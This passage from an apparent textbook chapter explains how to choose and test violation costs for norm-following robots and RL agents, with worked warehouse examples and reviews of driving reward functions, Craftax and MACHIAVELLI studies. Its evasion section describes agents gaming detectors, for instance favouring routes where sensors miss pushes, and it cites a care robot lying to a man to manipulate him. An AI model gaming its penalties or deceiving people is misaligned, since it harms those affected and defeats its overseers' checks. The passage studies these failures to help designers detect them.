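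The detailed insulin problem has only 286 combinations of situation and time, and the planner solved it in 44 to 59 milliseconds on a laptop. But it had to examine 84% to 95% of them, so its search method saved little work. The number of possible outcomes can grow exponentially with the length of a plan, and the planner compares the outcomes of every plan it keeps. Kolker and colleagues expect running time and memory use to grow exponentially too, and recommend the method for small problems that need more ethical scrutiny.

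### Falling back on a prohibition

Jones and Wray suggest a much simpler response, in which a robot treats a norm as a prohibition when the cost of violating it is unknown.

Minimax regret offers some support for this. Suppose the designer is sure that c is at least 1 but unsure how high it could be. If the upper limit is u, plan B's maximum regret is u − 6 once u is above 8, while plan C's is always 7, so the rule selects C when u is above 13. If the designer can't name an upper limit, every plan with a push has unlimited regret, and the plan without one has the smallest maximum regret. The prohibition adds at most 7 unnecessary moves.

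The argument assumes that a patrol without violations exists, but none existed in Jones and Wray's hard layout. Suppose the only possible patrol takes 26 moves and pushes one person, and missing the patrol is as bad as 500 moves because nobody would check for fires. Staying put is then better only if c is above 474. A supervisor who cannot say whether a push is as bad as 4 moves or 9 can still be sure that it is less bad than 474, so the designer can send the robot on patrol.

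The more norms of unknown cost the robot treats as prohibitions, the more likely it is to have no permitted route. If there are ten such norms, and each independently blocks every route on one night in five, the robot can complete its patrol on only 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of nights.

The default is therefore reasonable when the detour is short or a failed task does little harm. For other tasks, the designer should estimate the cost of failure and have the robot either relax the prohibition, as in Jones and Wray's repair, or call someone.

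### When to stop and ask

A question is worth asking if the answer could change the plan and the improvement is likely to exceed the cost of waiting. Suppose c is equally likely to be 1 or 9 and the supervisor knows which. Without asking her, the robot follows B at an expected cost of 19. If it asks, it can follow A at a cost of 13 when c is 1 and C at a cost of 20 when c is 9, which averages 16.5. The answer is worth 19 − 16.5 = 2.5 moves.

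At half a second per move, the answer is worth just over a second on a single patrol, so the robot shouldn't interrupt one to ask. But if the same choice comes up on 200 nights, the answer is worth 500 moves, or about four minutes, so the designer should ask once, before the first patrol. The same reasoning applies to moral information, and MacAskill and colleagues devote a chapter to it.

The supervisor may also be wrong. If her answer is correct only three times in four, the mean of c is 3 when she says 1, so the robot should follow B, at an expected cost of 17. When she says 9, the mean is 7, and the robot should follow C, at an expected cost of 20. The two costs average 18.5, so her answer is worth only half a move per patrol.

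Asking is worth more in the case with a 1% chance that c is 1,000. Without asking, the robot would follow C at a cost of 20. If someone could tell it the true value of c, it would follow A 99% of the time, and the average cost would fall to 13.07. The designer should find out where the extreme figure came from before discarding it or letting it determine every patrol. It may be a typing error, or it may come from the only person who knows that a night-shift worker has brittle bones.

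In an emergency, the delay from asking someone can do more harm than the answer would prevent. In the detailed insulin case, if Hal needed ten minutes to find Carla and ask her permission, he would have only a 40% chance of surviving until she replied. A robot on its way to an injured worker is in a similar position, so the designer has to ask the supervisor about such cases beforehand.

The plan also includes what the robot does while it waits for an answer. If it stops in a doorway, it may delay more people than it would have pushed. A supervisor who receives twenty questions a night may also start approving whatever the robot proposes. The planner can reduce the number of questions by asking only when a break-even cost lies inside the range.

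## Testing whether the costs behave as intended

After choosing a violation cost, a designer has to check whether it makes the robot treat people as intended. The checks below start with a calculation that needs no robot and end with people questioning a finished plan. In the warehouse examples, the cost of a push, c, is 5 moves.

### Turning costs into exchange rates

The easiest check is to express each cost as a trade and ask whether anyone would accept it. If c is 5 and each move takes half a second, the robot will push someone to save 6 moves, or three seconds. A supervisor who has no opinion about "c = 5" may well have one about whether saving three seconds justifies pushing someone.

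Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, applied this kind of check to self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers in which a simulated or real car learns to drive by maximising a reward, and examined ten of them closely. One of the ten describes a system called CIRL. Every tenth of a second, the car earns points equal to its speed in km/h, and it loses points for various faults. At 60 km/h it earns 600 points a second, so each penalty can be converted into driving time:

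| Fault | Points lost | Equivalent driving time |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian or another vehicle | 100 | 0.17 seconds |
| Hitting a tree or a pole | 50 | 0.08 seconds |
| Driving on the sidewalk for one second | 1,000 | 1.7 seconds |

Hardly anyone would agree that hitting two trees is as bad as hitting a pedestrian, or that driving on an empty sidewalk for one second is as bad as hitting ten pedestrians.

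The scoring still discourages crashes, because a crash ends the drive and the car earns nothing more. By Knox and colleagues' figures, a safe 1 km trip earns 36,000 points and a trip that ends in a crash halfway earns 16,900. Of the 19,100 points lost, 18,000 are for the distance not driven, 1,000 for a second in the opposite lane and only 100 for the collision. The car loses fewer points by crashing as it gets closer to its destination, although hitting someone there is just as bad.

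Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They could calculate both totals for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven gave the crash the higher total. (One of the seven came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

For the other two, they calculated how often the car could crash before staying parked became the better option. If G is the total reward for a trip, the car is indifferent when a chance p of arriving safely satisfies

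G(parked) = p × G(safe trip) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

This is a standard gamble applied to a reward function instead of a person. Solving for p gives the number of safe trips that make up for one crash, which is p ÷ (1 − p).

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely | Safe trips per crash | Distance per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd, 40 m | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 25.1 | 1.02 km |
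| Crossing a junction, 20 m | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 0.11 km |

(For the crash in the first row, Knox and colleagues print −515.71, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. Their final result includes it.)

The stricter of the two functions therefore ranks driving above staying parked even if the car hits something every 1.1 km. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 crash about 2,000 times less often than that rate. The estimate is rough because it relies on police-reported collisions and on assumptions about trip lengths and speeds, but errors in these are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

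Developers can have a reason to set the crash penalty too low. A car that has just started learning crashes constantly, so under a realistic penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. Someone has to decide what that true value is, but the eight research teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their numbers by trial and error until the car drove well enough. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) also lists the way reward functions combine their objectives as one of the field's shortcomings.

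### Changing the setting

Costs that a designer has tuned by trial and error may suit only the conditions of the trials. To find out, the designer can change one feature of the situation at a time, note when the robot's plan flips, and ask whether a moral difference explains the flip. Here are four such tests with c at 5:

| Change | Robot's choice before | Robot's choice after |
|---|---|---|
| A new rack lengthens the detour from 4 moves to 6 | Goes round | Pushes |
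| The program divides the floor into cells half as wide, so a 4-move detour becomes 8 moves | Goes round | Pushes |
| Two people stand on the short route instead of three, and the detour takes 12 moves | Goes round | Pushes both |
| Completing a 26-move patrol becomes worth 100 moves instead of 50 | Accepts up to 4 pushes | Accepts up to 14 pushes |

The new rack makes the detour a second longer, which is a reason to push if the supervisor thinks a push is as bad as a delay of between two and three seconds. The finer grid leaves the distance, the delay and the people the same, so this flip is a fault, and the designer has to double c to correct it.

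The third flip is open to dispute. A utilitarian can say that pushing three people is worse than pushing two, so avoiding it justifies a longer detour. Someone who shares Rawls's worry about adding up losses to different people may ask why a worker should lose protection because a colleague has walked away. Whether the last flip is justified depends on why the manager raised the patrol's value. If she has learned that fires are more likely than she thought, the extra pushes may be justified. If she only wanted the robot to skip fewer patrols, she has probably allowed ten more pushes without noticing.

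The reward function for driving through a crowd has a fault like the grid's. The car loses about a point a second until it arrives or reaches a time limit of 120 seconds, so staying parked loses it about 120 points. Doubling the time limit raises that loss to about 240 and lowers the number of safe trips needed to make up for a crash from 25 to 10. A collision every 0.42 km is then acceptable under the function, although pedestrians are as easy to injure as before.

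The designer should also change something that does matter morally and check whether the plan changes. If the robot pushes a worker who is carrying a sheet of glass as readily as one with empty hands, the model probably has no fact representing the glass.

This test matters most for costs that a program has learned from data. In their Craftax study, Singh and colleagues fitted a scoring function to pairs of games, using their own rule to label the better game in each pair. One set of games involved unprovoked attacks on hostile creatures, and no game in it contained more than one violation. When two games had the same score of 40, the fitted function rated the one with three violations higher (−21.9) than the one with a single violation (−26.2). It had learned to penalize a violation, but it ranked games with additional violations in the wrong order.

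### Looking for evasion

A plan can have a low total because it does little harm, or because it does harm that the program doesn't record. To tell these apart, the designer has to test the detector as well as the planner.

Craftax records a player's achievements, but it marks the killing of each type of creature only once per game, so an agent that kills ten cows looks the same as one that kills a single cow. Singh and colleagues wrote a detector that counts kills by comparing the creatures alive before and after each step. In tests, it counted no kills for an agent that never attacked and many for one that always attacked. It still misses a kill if a new creature takes the dead one's place in the program's memory within the same step.

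A definition can also leave gaps. In the task about unprovoked attacks, killing a hostile creature more than five tiles away was a violation, while killing a closer one counted as self-defence. An agent could avoid the penalty by walking up to the creature first, and would be penalised for shooting back at a distant attacker. A low violation count is evidence about the cost only if the agent had something to gain from the violation. This task tested very little, because even an agent with no penalties committed the violation in only about 1 step in 70,000.

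In the warehouse, the designer can stage pushes with a padded dummy in every part of the building. Suppose the robot's sensors record nine in ten pushes in the lit aisles but only four in ten in the dark ones. If the robot learns from recorded violations, a push then costs it an average of 4.5 moves in the lit aisles and 2 in the dark ones. The robot will tend to take routes where its sensors miss people, so the recorded number of pushes may fall while the real number rises.

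The harm can also take a form that the costs don't cover. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balancing Progress and Safety* that research on learned driving has long treated safety only as a penalty for collisions, ignoring the risks a car takes beforehand. Under such a penalty, a car that passes five centimetres from a cyclist has the same cost as one that leaves two metres.

To look for harm of this kind, the designer can run the planner with c at 0 and again with c at 5, and compare everything that happens, including events with no assigned cost. If pushes fall from 30 to 5 but blocked fire exits rise from 2 to 20, the cost has replaced one harm with another. The designer needs a fairly complete list of harms to make this comparison. Knox and colleagues judged that all ten reward functions they examined left out at least one consequence that matters, such as the passengers'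 experience or the effects on people outside the car.

Knox and colleagues also suggest a test for a single suspicious plan. The designer changes the plan just enough to remove the bad behaviour, then calculates both totals. If the original has the better total, the costs encourage the behaviour. A typical example is an agent that moves in circles to collect a reward for progress repeatedly, without reaching its goal.

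### Looking at single episodes

A robot that pushes one person every night averages as many pushes per night as one that pushes nobody for nine nights and ten people on the tenth. Singh and colleagues designed their study to separate such cases. They tested a fixed penalty for each kill, in addition to the weighted sum, the limit on average kills and the budget for each game. In some of the fixed-penalty runs, the first or the fourth kill also ended the game.

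For a budget of k kills, an agent that kills v creatures in a game receives

σ(12 × (k + 0.5 − v)) × score − v

where σ is a smooth switch that is close to 1 for large positive numbers and close to 0 for large negative ones. With a budget of one kill, a game with a score of 34 is worth 32.9 if the agent kills one creature, and −1.9 if it kills two.

The program applies this formula to each game and then averages the results. Suppose two agents always score 34. One kills a creature in every game, while the other kills none in nine games and ten in the tenth. A weighted sum gives them equal values at any weight, because their average scores and average kills are the same. Under the budget, the first agent averages 32.9 per game and the second 29.6.

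Singh and colleagues evaluated each setting over about 2,400 games. When they plotted average score against average kills, the four methods fell along the same curve. They had expected this, because a weighted sum can reach any point on a curve of averages. The three agents below had fairly similar average scores but differed in their worst games:

| Method | Average score | Games with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of games |
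|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (weight 0.1) | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Limit on the average (0.5 kills) | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Budget for each game (1 kill) | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |

The fairer comparison is between the last two rows, which amount to about 31 and about 10 games over the limit. Singh and colleagues report that the difference in the worst tenth of games is statistically significant, but each setting had only three training runs, and the margins of error (± 0.03 and ± 0.07) meet at 1.11.

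The contrast was sharper in the task about overharvesting wood. The agent with a limit on its average took 3.73 units too many in its worst tenth of games, while the agent with a per-game budget took 1.14. However, the agent with the per-game budget had little incentive to use it in this task.

The budget agent also received a running total of its score and violations, which could have explained its advantage. To check, Singh and colleagues gave the same information to an agent trained on a weighted sum. Its worst games were much like those of an ordinary weighted-sum agent with a similar score (1.12 kills against 1.18), so the information alone was not enough to produce the budget agent's advantage.

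A budget limits how many creatures the agent can kill, and the agent may use all of it. With a budget of one, the agent killed a creature in roughly half of its games (the paper gives both 48% and 56%). Raising the budget to two and then four kills did not improve the average score, but it increased the kills in the worst tenth of games to 1.5 and then 2.1.

Singh and colleagues accept averages for things like electricity use, where a low day makes up for a high one. They argue that ethical harms are different because good conduct in one game does not undo harm in another. That is true, but it doesn't show that ten kills in one game are worse than one kill in each of ten games, since the kills can't be undone in either case. A utilitarian who thinks every kill is equally bad has no reason to care how the kills are distributed across games.

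A limit for each episode needs a further reason, such as that the same worker receives all three pushes, or that the harms make each other worse, like the two crates that blocked both exits. The designer also has to justify where an episode begins and ends. If a robot is allowed to push one person per patrol, and the manager splits the nightly patrol in half, the robot is then allowed to push two people a night.

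Rare bad episodes are easy to miss in testing. If a robot exceeds its limit on 1% of patrols, there is about a 5% chance that 300 test patrols will include no such case. The designer should therefore keep the count for every patrol and look at the worst ones individually.

### Letting people question the plan

People who work near the robot may object to something the designer never thought to test. They need a way to ask about a plan before they can say what is wrong with it.

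Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans*, describe a robot that looks after an elderly man called Frank and has to get him to exercise. It can beg him, or it can exploit his affection by claiming that its owners will decommission it if he doesn't stay healthy. If the robot's plan includes the lie, a reviewer can ask why it doesn't beg instead. The system then adds the reviewer's suggestion to the planning problem as a constraint and runs the planner again. It evaluates both plans by an ethical principle the reviewer has chosen, and reports that the first is impermissible because lying is bad, while the second is permissible because begging is not. This is a contrastive explanation, which explains one option by comparing it with another.

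The later system by Krarup and colleagues works in the same way. Users can ask why a plan includes an action, leaves one out or puts two in a certain order, and can repeat the question under another principle. If no plan fits both the user's suggestion and the principle, the system drops the principle to show what the suggestion would violate.

A planner that minimises cost could explain its choice by giving the totals. With c at 5, patrol B (14 moves and one push) costs 19 and patrol C (20 moves and no pushes) costs 20. If the supervisor asks why the robot doesn't avoid the last push, the answer is that avoiding it would take 6 more moves and a push counts as 5. If she replies that the detour is worth it, the designer learns that c should be above 6.

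Krarup and colleagues recruited 300 people for an online study of whether explanations help people understand a robot's ethics. They excluded anyone who took less than 3 minutes or more than 30, which left 245. Each participant read the lever version of the trolley problem, followed by a robot's verdict and the reason for it. The reason came from utilitarianism, deontology or the do-no-harm principle. Some participants read only the verdict on pulling the lever, while others also read the verdict on leaving it alone. This made six groups of 37 to 44 people.

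Participants then read the footbridge case and predicted the robot's verdict rather than giving their own. They rated how likely the robot was to judge pushing the man ethical, refraining ethical, both, or neither.

People who had read the utilitarian explanation thought the robot more likely to approve of pushing, and less likely to approve of refraining, than did people who had read either of the other explanations. These differences were statistically significant with and without the contrast. Adding the contrast generally made them larger, but the increase was not significant. Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may have worked out the missing half of the comparison for themselves.

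The comparison between the utilitarian and deontology groups is the most informative. Both groups read that pulling the lever was permissible but predicted different verdicts on pushing the man, so they must have used the reasons and not just the verdict they read. The do-no-harm group read that pulling the lever was impermissible, so they could have predicted the same for pushing the man without understanding why.

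Participants given the deontological explanation learned only that pulling a lever is not inherently bad. To predict that the robot would object to pushing a man off a bridge, they had to judge for themselves that pushing him is bad. They were right because the programmers had made the same judgement. If a programmer had entered 0 for the push by mistake, they would have predicted wrongly. The study covered one pair of simple dilemmas, and no participant had to find an incorrect number, so it is better evidence that people can recognise a principle than that they would notice a badly chosen cost.

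### Scoring violations in text games

Most of these checks need many varied situations in which violations are possible. *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text adventure games with over half a million scenes. The player chooses from a list of actions, and labels mark which ones involve killing, stealing, deception or another violation. As in MoralityGym, the record of violations is separate from the points an agent earns. Pan and colleagues found some tension between earning points and behaving ethically, but concluded that agents can do both.

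One of their agents had a violation cost called an "artificial conscience". A language model estimated how harmful each action was, and if the estimate exceeded a threshold, the program subtracted a penalty from the action's value during training.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, leave the trained agent as it is and steer its choices during play. They trained a separate classifier to recognise each kind of violation, then combined its preferences with the agent's:

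probability of an action = (1 − α) × agent's probability + α × classifier's probability

The agent plays as before when α is 0, and the classifier makes every choice when α is 1. The test used ten of the games. The table gives points as a percentage of those available, and violations relative to those of an agent that plays at random, which are set at 100.

| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing |
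|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 | 162 |
| Trained with artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 102 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 101 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 50 |
| Steered using the true labels | 13.1 | 82 | 30 |

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that steering gives better alignment than the artificial conscience, but the artificial conscience loses far fewer points for a similar reduction in total violations. Compared with the agent trained only for points, it scores 2 points lower and reduces violations by 56. Steering at α = 0.5 scores 14 points lower and reduces violations by 62. At α = 1, the steered agent earns no more than random play and commits only about 5% fewer violations.

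Steering does better than the artificial conscience on the violation it targets. Each steered agent targeted only one kind of violation, so the total is an average over several agents, while the figure for killing comes from the agent steered away from killing. With α at 1, that agent killed half as often as the one with the artificial conscience. Even so, the classifiers missed about one violation in ten.

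Avoiding one kind of violation also changed how often the agents committed others. Killing and physical harm tended to fall together, while deception and spying tended to rise. Mujtaba and colleagues think this is because the games often offer a milder violation, such as a lie, as the alternative to a killing. The total counts a lie and a killing as one violation each, so it stays the same when an agent replaces a killing with a lie. Scoring the change properly would require deciding how many lies are as bad as one killing.

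In another experiment, Mujtaba and colleagues ran the steering in reverse on agents with an artificial conscience. Deception, killing and intended harm rose almost to the levels of agents trained only for points. A penalty that worked during training may therefore have little effect once someone changes the settings, so the designer has to test the system with the settings people use.

### An audit record

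A later engineer can repeat these checks only if the designer has written down what the numbers were for. Just one of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined fully described its reward function, when a drive ended, how long a time step lasted and how the program discounted later rewards. For the other nine, they had to ask the researchers. A record for one violation cost can be as short as this:

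| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Norm | The robot does not push a standing worker aside on a routine patrol. Each push counts once. |
| Unit | Moves of half a second, on the present floor grid |
| Cost | 5 |
| Source | The supervisor's choices between a certain push and a risk of extra moves |
| Range | 4 to 9, from her answers to other questions |
| Known break-even costs | 2 (patrol A to B) and 6 (patrol B to C) |
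| Date of review | 1 October 2026, and again if the racks, the grid or the value of a patrol changes |

The break-even cost of 6 lies inside the range, so the next reviewer should begin there.
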